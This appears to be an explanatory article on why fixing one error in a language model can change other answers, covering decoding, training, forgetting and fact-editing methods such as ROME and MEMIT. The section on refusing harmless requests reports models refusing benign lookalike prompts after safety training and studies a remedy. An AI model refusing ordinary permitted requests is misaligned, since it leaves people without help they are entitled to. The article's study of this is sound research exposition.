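# Why fixing one error in a language model can cause others, and why rewording a question can change the answer

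## How a language model is trained and how it produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When given a question, it continues the text with an answer. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are language models that people use through a chat window. The model computes its answers from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a long training process has adjusted. Because programmers don't write the answers, developers who find a wrong one usually train the model further, which can also change answers they didn't mean to change. Errors are also hard to find, because the model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

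Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, describe a case in which correcting one error caused another. FLAN-T5, a model Google released in 2022, had to pick which of four items is not a kind of research suitable for evaluation, in a multiple-choice question about public relations. It chose "Media Release", but the correct answer in the key was "Behavior study". (The key looks doubtful, since a media release is hardly research, but the experiment only needs a target answer.) Jin and Ren trained the model on that one question until it gave the key's answer. Before the correction, FLAN-T5 had rightly classed "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. Afterwards it classed them as not duplicates, though the two tasks have no obvious connection.

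An ordinary new release can also get a question wrong that the previous version answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) report in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey. They picked this example after the fact, so it doesn't indicate how common such failures are.

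A medical trial published in 2026 gives an example of how wording can affect an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 adults in the UK decided what to do about an illness at home, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The University of Oxford, which led the trial, lists very different answers to slightly different questions among the three main problems it found.

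### From text to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in short chunks called tokens. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is often split into several. The model's vocabulary of tokens is fixed, and had between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens in the models Jin and Ren used. The model combines the text so far with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, which produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is a stronger candidate to come next.

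A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only the gaps between logits matter: add the same amount to all of them and the probabilities stay as they were.

Jin and Ren give the logits for the first word of each answer in their example. Before the correction, the token "duplicates" had a logit of −2.23 and "not" had −2.30. Their exponentials are about 0.108 and 0.100. If these were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, "duplicates" would have a probability of 51.7% and "not" 48.3%. Over the full vocabulary, both probabilities would be smaller but in the same ratio. The table gives these two-token probabilities for both questions.

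| Question | First token of the answer | Logit before | Share before | Logit after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation research (the one corrected) | Behavior | −2.56 | 37% | −1.72 | 61% |
| | Media | −2.03 | 63% | −2.18 | 39% |
| Losing weight (the one damaged) | Duplicates | −2.23 | 51.7% | −2.63 | 48.3% |
| | Not | −2.30 | 48.3% | −2.56 | 51.7% |

On the weight-loss question, both logits fell. The logit for "Duplicates" fell by 0.40 and the other by 0.26, so "Duplicates" went from leading by 0.07 to trailing by 0.07.

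Choosing a token from these probabilities is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" might have a probability of 0.92 and so is chosen. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and this repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. An early choice therefore affects everything after it. Greedy decoding also exaggerates small changes. The share of "duplicates" dropped by about three and a half percentage points, which was enough to reverse the answer.

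The alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. If FLAN-T5 had sampled between the two tokens, it would have begun with "duplicates" in about 52 of 100 runs before the correction and 48 after it. Someone who asked the question once before and once after would have learned almost nothing about the correction's effect. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. Values below one widen the gaps between logits and make the most likely token even more likely, and a temperature of zero is by convention greedy decoding.

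The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes mostly from the decoding rule. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) disputes the common description of language models as inherently random, because greedy decoding gives the same output every time if the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment are all fixed. The numerical environment can vary because servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test in which one prompt was run through Qwen3-8B under greedy decoding, alone and in four different batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the original at the 58th token. The other three batches reproduced it exactly. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that such divergence is possible but not how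 often it happens.

The haemorrhage case is therefore less clear than it first appears. Chatbots usually sample, so the bad advice may have been due to chance, and the "very similar" messages may still have differed in some medically relevant detail. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer example. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered "Greek" to a factual question, but answered "film" to one paraphrase and "English" to another. Sampling was switched off, so chance in the decoding cannot explain the change. A paraphrase here means a rewording that asks for exactly the same information, and a second model checked that the meaning had not changed. Yu and colleagues had trained their paraphrase generator to provoke mistakes, so these rewordings are harder than most users would type.

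### How training sets the weights

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing. For a single token, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. In the two-way shares above, "Behavior" rose from 37%, a loss of 0.99, to 61%, a loss of 0.49.

To lower the loss, the training program works out the gradient, a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

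new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The step size is small because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current weights. Training repeats this step with new examples each time. The loss covers only the examples in the current step, so if FLAN-T5 trains on a question about public relations, no term in the formula keeps its answer to a question about losing weight from changing.

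Pre-training comes first and uses most of the training text. The model works through a vast collection of documents, and at each position the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* puts the amount for large models at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of grammar and facts, and abilities such as translation and summarising emerge although nobody sets them as tasks. A pre-trained model is poorly suited to conversation, and may well continue a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in documents.

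Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts paired with the responses the developers want. It uses the same loss as before, applied to the tokens of the desired response. A few thousand pairs can teach a model to answer questions, and to do so in a particular tone and format. Jin and Ren's correction was supervised fine-tuning on one prompt and one desired answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of being given the desired ones. A scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, from a second model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check such as running code. Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrase generator this way. For each question, it produced a group of candidate rewordings. A candidate scored zero if it changed the meaning, and it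 earned points for differing from the others in its group and for causing the model under test to answer incorrectly. A separate penalty discouraged the generator from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers who train this way control the result only through the score, so behavior they did not intend also becomes more frequent if it raises the score.

The order of these three stages became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, according to MLOps Community's *Pretraining*. Developers call the later stages post-training. *Post-training methods for language models* (Eyceoz and Stevens, 2025) describes post-training as making a general foundation "useful, safe, and domain-specific". In ordinary full training, every stage adjusts the same weights, so post-training can also change the weights that store facts.

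### Correcting a program and correcting a model

A programmer who finds that an accounting program computes a tax wrongly can look for the line of source code responsible and change it. Such fixes break other things often enough that engineers keep tests to catch these failures, called regressions. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the term to language models. The symptoms are similar, but a programmer can read which other parts of the program depend on the altered line, and nobody can read a language model's weights that way. The weights that produce a wrong answer also help produce countless others, and developers do not know which of the billions of weights to adjust, as the researcher Eric Mitchell explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023). In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues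 (2025) trained a model on a fanciful text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, and the model then described polluted water as possibly vermilion.

Mitchell's example was the British prime minister, then Rishi Sunak. Suppose developers want an older model to learn the name. If they change the weights too little, the model may produce "Rishi Sunak" only after one particular sequence of words and still get the question wrong when it is reworded. If they change the weights too much, the correction may affect other questions too, and the model may also name Sunak as the prime minister of India.

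Developers have three common ways to correct a model. The most common is retraining, which usually means more post-training on top of the existing weights because starting over is expensive. The second is model editing, which computes a change to selected weights in order to alter one fact. MEND, a method from Mitchell's group, does this by filtering the gradient of the correction. It made reliable edits to a model with more than ten billion weights, but the edits began to conflict with one another when there were many of them. The third is changing the system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, which leaves the weights alone. A developer can rewrite or withdraw a system prompt in minutes. However, the model processes that text along with every question, so a change can also affect answers to unrelated questions, and it helps only to the extent that training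 has made the model follow such instructions. Mitchell's group also tried keeping corrections in an outside list that a companion program consults when a relevant question comes up, which Mitchell compared to a notebook in a student's back pocket.

### What people mean by an error

Which of these remedies makes sense depends on what has gone wrong, and people use the word "error" loosely. Often they mean a single wrong reply to one wording of a question, perhaps sampled by bad luck. The advice to lie down in a dark room was a dangerous error of this kind, but a developer could not tell from it alone whether the model would handle most descriptions of a haemorrhage correctly.

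When people say that a model "has a fact wrong", they usually mean that it gives the wrong answer in most wordings of the question, not just in one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on several paraphrases of each question, with sampling off, and separately counts the questions a model gets right in at least one wording, by majority vote, and in all wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 76.3% of questions in the original wording, 75.1% by majority vote, and only 58.5% in every wording. So for a sizeable share of the questions, whether GPT-4.1 "gets it wrong" depends on which count is used.

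People also use "error" to mean a general bad habit, such as guessing when the model lacks the information. In the same experiments, GPT-4o correctly answered 19.8% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short and mostly obscure factual questions, and GPT-4.1 mini answered 15.7%, so the two had roughly equal knowledge. But GPT-4o left 55.8% of the questions unanswered and got 24.4% wrong, while GPT-4.1 mini left only 4.4% unanswered and got 79.9% wrong. A developer could correct a hundred of those wrong answers one at a time, and the model might still guess at the next obscure question.

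## How training on one example changes the answers to others

A yes/no model with three weights is small enough to show by hand how correcting one answer changes others.

### A model with three weights

Every question for this model has three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and the model has one weight per feature. It adds up the weights of the features that are present, and the sum is the logit for "yes". With only two possible answers, softmax simplifies to

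*p*(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit))

so the model answers yes when the logit is above zero. The weights start at −0.5, −0.5 and 1.

| Question | Features | Right answer | *p*(yes) at the start | After one step on A | After one step on A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | yes | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | no | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| D | (0, 0, 1) | yes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

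At the start, the model gets B and D right and A wrong. A's logit is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.27. The target probability is 1, so the error is 0.73. For a model this simple, the gradient rule from the previous section adds step size × error × feature to each weight. With a step size of 1, the first two weights rise by 0.73, to 0.23. The third stays at 1 because A lacks that feature.

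A's logit is now 0.46, and the model answers yes, as it should. But B depends on the first weight too. Its logit has risen from −0.5 to 0.23, so the model now wrongly answers yes to B. D shares no features with A and stays exactly where it was. In general,

change in another question's logit = step size × error on the trained question × overlap

where the overlap is the number of features the two questions share. For B this is 1 × 0.73 × 1. For A itself the overlap is 2, so its logit moves twice as far.

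A smaller step would not have fixed A without breaking B. The first two weights start equal and stay equal as they rise, so A's logit is always twice B's, and both cross zero at a step size of about 0.68. The model can answer all three questions correctly, for instance with weights of −1, 2 and 1, but training on A alone never reaches those weights because B does not appear in the loss. A step that uses A and B together fixes A and keeps B correct, as the last column shows. Mixing old examples into new training in this way is called replay.

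If the right answer to B had been yes, people would have welcomed the same change as generalisation. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so a training method cannot stop an example from changing the answers to other questions without also losing the ability to learn anything general from it.

### The general formula

In a real network nobody writes down the features, and training changes them along with everything else. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a version of the rule that still applies. (This is Yi Ren, not the Xiang Ren of Jin and Ren.) If the model takes one training step on question *u*, the effect on some other question *o* is

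change in log-probabilities for *o* ≈ −η × *A*(*o*) × *K*(*o*, *u*) × *G*(*u*)

where η is the step size. The formula comes from using the gradient twice. The gradient of the loss on *u* gives the change in the weights, and the gradient of the answer to *o* gives the effect of that change. The approximation ignores terms of order η².

*G* is the gap between the model's answer and the correct answer in the training example. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is the token's current probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. In the toy model, *G* was 0.27 − 1 = −0.73, and the minus sign in front of η turns that into an increase.

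*K*, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures the overlap between two questions. Each logit has a gradient, which lists how strongly every weight affects it. *K* is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two questions' gradients, so it is large when the same weights matter to both. In the toy model, the gradients are the features, and *K* is the number of shared features. In a language model, *K* is a table with a row and a column for every token, so raising one token's logit on one question can change a different token's logit on another.

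*A* converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each logit's change, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) demonstrates the formula on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" for a 9, which looks similar, but barely changed its answer for a 0. These effects added up over many steps and faded only near the end of training.

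Another of Ren's experiments used artificial data in which some examples had the wrong label. At first, the network's answer to a mislabelled example moved towards the true class, because training on similar, correctly labelled examples influenced the answer more than training on the wrong label did. As the network learned those similar examples, its errors on them shrank, so they had less influence and the answer moved back towards the wrong label.

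In a language model, the formula applies to each token of the response in turn. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that it explains why fine-tuning can strengthen one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the response it learned for another.

### Pushing an answer down

The training described so far only raises the probability of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. But if developers run DPO for too long, even the preferred responses can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call the cause the squeezing effect.

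Because of the softmax function, training that pushes one answer down also changes the probabilities of the others. The logit of the answer being pushed down falls by the step size times (1 − its probability). Every other logit rises by the step size times its own probability, so the most likely of them rises the most. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and one step of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are 71%, 21%, 7% and 1%. The second and third answers lost probability even though the step was meant to lower only the fourth. If the preferred response was the one at 10%, it lost more than a quarter of its probability.

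DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If both responses were single tokens, the two pushes would together raise one logit, lower the other and leave the rest unchanged. But real responses run to many tokens and soon diverge. After that, each push acts on a different preceding text, so one can offset the other only to the extent that *K* carries its effect from one text to the other.

The effect is worst when the rejected response was already improbable. *G* is then close to its full size, so training pushes hard against an answer that the model would hardly ever have given. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that take images as well as text, found that squeezing occurs in this situation. DPO weakens its push once the model clearly favours the preferred response, but often not enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*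 (2026) proposes weakening the push against rejected responses further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead proposes changing the training procedure to avoid the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, which its analysis identifies as the source of the problem.

Reinforcement learning also makes some answers less likely. When a model gets a maths problem wrong, training may penalise the whole response, including the steps that were right. Ren describes work with Wenlong Deng and others that identified the tokens in those correct steps and exempted them from the penalty, which made training more stable and improved the models' reasoning.

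### Refusing harmless requests

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tested whether spill-over explains this. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with normal responses and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models learned to handle more than 90% of harmful requests safely, but the refusal rate for harmless lookalikes also rose, to over 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during training, although the model generally still answered such requests.

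Lu and colleagues then used 25 harmful, 25 lookalike and 25 ordinary prompts to estimate *K* for the first token of the reply, which largely decides whether the model refuses. The overlap between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high at the start of training and stayed high. The two kinds of prompt had similar effects on the weights, so teaching the model how to respond to one also taught it to respond similarly to the other.

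*G* offers a likely reason why 1,000 refusals could outweigh 20,000 normal responses. An untrained model already gives something like a normal response to an ordinary instruction, so the gap there is small. It rarely refuses a harmful request, so the gap is large for each refusal in the training data.

If overlap causes the unwanted refusals, reducing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and lookalikes, and the estimated *K* between them fell substantially. The table shows the results on 938 harmful prompts and on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 lookalikes not used in training. For comparison, it includes models that saw the same extra lookalikes mixed into ordinary safety training.

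| Model | Lookalikes answered: ordinary safety training | With lookalikes mixed in | With the extra stage | Harmful prompts handled safely: ordinary | With lookalikes mixed in | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

This is decent evidence for the spill-over account, because simply showing the models the lookalikes did much less than separating the lookalikes from the harmful prompts. But the extra stage also had side effects. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 56% to 51%, and a judge model chose its replies over the ordinary version's in only 46% of comparisons.

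### Where the formula stops helping

The formula is accurate only for small steps, and the step in the toy example was too large. For question A, the formula predicts that *p*(yes) will rise from 0.27 to 0.78, but it rises only to 0.61. With a step a tenth of the size, the predicted and actual values are both 0.299. Real corrections take many small steps, but *K* depends on the weights, so each step changes the overlap that governs the next one. Ren relies on the weaker assumption that the ranking stays stable, so the questions most affected at one point in training are still the most affected later. In the digit network, the ranking was stable after a messy early period, even though the sizes of the overlaps changed a lot.

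The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. To compute *K* exactly, a developer needs a gradient for every token in the vocabulary, and each gradient has an entry for every weight. With 50,000 tokens and seven billion weights, that is 350 trillion numbers for one position in one prompt, so Lu and colleagues had to approximate *K*. To know what a correction will break, a developer would also have to repeat the calculation for every question users might ask, and nobody can list all of those questions.

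The formula is therefore more useful for explaining side effects than for predicting them. To predict them, researchers have instead used statistics on which answers models forget after further training.

### Which answers a correction costs

The loss of an earlier ability through later training is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *K* helps explain the FLAN-T5 example from the previous section, where correcting an answer about public relations made an answer about losing weight wrong. The correction lowered the logits for "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the public relations question, which did no harm there because both tokens had almost no chance of being chosen. But Jin and Ren found that about 8% and 11% of these changes carried over to the weight-loss question, where the same two tokens had the highest logits and were almost tied.

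Jin and Ren measured how common this is by correcting errors in three models and retesting each model on 3,600 examples from its earlier training. Depending on the set-up, between 1% and 10% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong (these changes are called negative flips). The net loss of accuracy after a single correction was about 8% for BART0, the smallest model, and under 0.15% for the two FLAN-T5 models. Net figures understate the damage because answers that become right offset some of the negative flips.

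Later corrections also undid some earlier ones. More than 95% of corrections worked immediately after training. But when Jin and Ren made them one after another in the same model without replay, only 67% to 83% of the FLAN-T5 corrections still worked at the end, depending on the set-up.

They then tried to forecast which examples a correction would make a model forget. They scored the forecasts with F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that were flagged; a perfect forecast scores 100. If training changes only the model's last layer, *K* takes little computation, and a forecast based on it scored about 70 for BART0 and 68 for the smaller FLAN-T5. When training changed the whole model, the same method scored 43 for BART0 and 13 for FLAN-T5. A trained forecasting model did better, at 67 and 52, but on FLAN-T5 this was only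 slightly better than the 48 scored by a simple rule that flags the examples earlier corrections had most often made the model forget.

That crude rule's success suggests that a model easily loses some knowledge whatever it learns next. Jin and Ren (2024) examined this on a larger scale in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, separately on each of 85 tasks, and measured how much worse it became at predicting about 140,000 documents from its pre-training. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

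One way to estimate each cell of the table is to give each task a number for how destructive it is, give each document a number for how fragile it is, and multiply the two. This method, called a rank-one approximation, accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting. Adding two more such pairs of numbers, which allows for certain tasks damaging certain documents in particular, raised the share to at least 69%. The pattern was simpler in the older models Pythia and MPT, where the share was over 88%, and more complex in the newer OLMo 2, where it was about 65%. If that trend continues, forgetting will be harder to predict in more capable models.

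It is unclear why learning a given task makes a model forget some documents more than others. OLMo forgot pages from the programming site Stack Overflow less when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. Forgetting hardly correlated with the similarity of the texts or with the overlap of gradients (0.06), although the formula predicts a link with overlap. Jin and Ren also multiplied each document's gradient by the actual change in the weights, which gives the first-order estimate of forgetting, and found that this estimate had almost no correlation with measured forgetting. Lu and colleagues had found a clear link between overlap and refusals, but they averaged over groups of prompts and looked at one kind of reply. Over a whole fine-tuning run and thousands of unrelated documents, the first-order estimate no longer predicts individual losses.

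The statistical pattern is useful even without an explanation. After testing just 30 documents on a newly trained model, Jin and Ren could predict the rest of its row, much as a film service predicts ratings. Their predictions had an F1 of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing. Developers can use such forecasts to choose which old examples to replay. In Jin and Ren's earlier work on sequences of corrections, replaying random old examples cut BART0's net loss from 9.3% to 5.8%, while replaying the ones their forecasting model flagged cut it to 1.6%.

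### Whether the size of the shift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a much simpler predictor, which requires no old examples at all. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ *p*ₒₗₔ(*y*) × log [*p*ₒₗₔ(*y*) / *p*ₙₑᵥ(*y*)]

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*, and the result is zero if their probabilities haven't changed. For question A in the toy model, where the probability of "yes" rose from 0.27 to 0.61, the result is 0.24. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this quantity only on the task the model is learning, and claim that it determines how much the model forgets about everything else.

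Researchers first compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions or software tool use, then tested them on six benchmarks of abilities the model already had. Versions trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier performance. Versions trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of their earlier performance.

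To find out why, they built a smaller experiment that they could run many times. They trained a network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone to tell even from odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even digit, so the network could be right in many different ways. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

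The best evidence that KL matters comes from a test in which Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set of fully correct digit labels lay closest to the network's existing answers, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning does not depend on the method itself. In their account, the advantage arises because the model learns from its own responses, which already had a fairly high probability, so it tends to settle on a correct solution near its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning can train the model on responses it would hardly ever have produced.

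Still, the rule is not mathematically guaranteed. In the toy model, raising only the second weight, to 0.96, would take A to the same 0.61, with the same KL divergence on A, but leave B correct. If KL divergence predicts forgetting in practice, it must be because ordinary training spreads its changes in a regular way. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting. They trained models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), and measured the average loss in performance on tasks outside the training. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

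| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

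Chen and colleagues dispute the role of KL divergence in forgetting. In two smaller models, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Sometimes a larger divergence came with less forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU with answers from a larger model, its KL divergence was 48.4 and it lost 28.9 points on other tasks. When it trained on its own correct answers, the divergence fell to 39.3 but the loss rose to 34.6 points. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning also made little difference in most cases.

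These results weaken the rule but don't refute it. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose KL values differ widely, from below 10 in some MMLU runs to above 1,000 on Countdown, and estimated each value from only 100 examples. Reinforcement learning still had the lowest KL and the least forgetting on every task. KL looks reasonable for comparing very different training runs on the same task, but poor for ranking similar runs or comparing tasks.

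The two groups agree that a model forgets less when it learns from its own current responses. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after repeated training on a fixed set of correct answers that it had generated before training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the correct answers a model generates form the closest fully correct distribution to its starting point, so training on them should change the model little, but repeated training on the same old answers carried it a long way from where it began. When Chen and colleagues instead had models write new answers before each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting and reached comparable or better scores on the new task.

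This protection probably has a limit. Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one bell curve stood for a model's old knowledge and another for the new task. The equivalent of reinforcement learning moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely intact, but as they placed the target further from anything the model already produced, this method began to cause forgetting too.

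## Editing a single fact in the model's weights

Model editing changes only selected weights to try to correct one fact without affecting other answers. If a smaller, better-placed change is enough to prevent side effects, model editing should avoid them.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In one of the paper's examples, ROME alters the model GPT-2 XL so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

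A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector (a list of numbers), which the layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. To find out where the answer "Seattle" comes from, Meng and colleagues ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle's location and recorded every vector. They then added random noise to the tokens of the name "Space Needle", which tends to make the model lose the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one vector to its recorded value. If the model answered "Seattle" again, the restored vector must have carried information about the location.

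Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) investigates whether such tracing helps an editor choose which layer to change.

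ROME treats the last weight matrix of one feed-forward network, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the vector that enters *W* when the model reads the subject's name. The value is the vector that comes out, *Wk*, and it carries what the model has stored about the subject. To get a stable key, ROME runs the model on the name after 50 random snippets of text and averages the results. It then searches for a new value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The last step changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

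new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* records how strongly ordinary text, sampled from Wikipedia, uses each direction in the space of keys. The formula also gives the effect on any other subject, with key *q*:

change in the value for *q* = (*v* − *Wk*) × (*q*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The fraction on the right is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that has no overlap with it. The same kind of overlap governs ordinary training. The toy questions from the previous section can serve as keys, with A = (1, 1, 0) and B = (1, 0, 0). If all three directions are equally common, editing A moves B's value half as far as A's. If the entry in *C* for the first direction is nine times the others, B's value moves only a tenth as far as A's, but the value for a subject with the key (0, 1, 0) moves nine tenths as far. ROME protects the kinds of key that ordinary text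 uses most by pushing the change towards rarer ones.

### The three standard tests

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains them with an edit that changes a model's answer about who the US president is from Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

- **Reliability:** the model should now complete "The President of the United States is" with "Joe Biden".
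- **Generalization:** it should also say "Joe Biden" when someone asks who currently holds the office.
- **Locality:** it should still name Emmanuel Macron as the president of France.

Generalization measures whether a correction still holds when the question is reworded, and locality measures the correction's side effects on other answers.

The locality test is easy to pass when it uses unrelated questions, because an edit is most likely to change answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, and tested each edit on neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent (MEND is the method from Eric Mitchell's group).

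| Method | Edit works | Holds under paraphrase | Neighbours unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The two fine-tuning rows show the dilemma that Mitchell described. Unconstrained fine-tuning damages neighbouring facts, but when it is tightly constrained, the edit often fails if the question is worded differently. ROME largely avoids both problems. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model edited with MEND also assigned the physicist Robert Millikan to medicine. The model edited with ROME still described him as an astronomer, which was wrong but matched the unedited model.

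These scores are generous, though. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would generate something else.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT computes many edits together and spreads them over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows a small error on each fact to get the best overall fit to the new and old facts. After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, GPT-J scored 98.9% on the edits and 88.6% on paraphrases, but its neighbour score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. When the team instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, all three scores were about 50%, the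 same as choosing at random between the old and new answers.

### Facts that follow from the edited fact

An edit can pass all three tests and still leave the model giving inconsistent answers. Suppose an older model names Liz Truss as the British prime minister, and an editor changes the answer to Rishi Sunak, who succeeded her in October 2022. Several other answers should also change, but some closely related ones should stay the same.

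| Question | Answer before the edit | Right answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Liz Truss | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the prime minister? | Hugh O'Leary | Akshata Murty |
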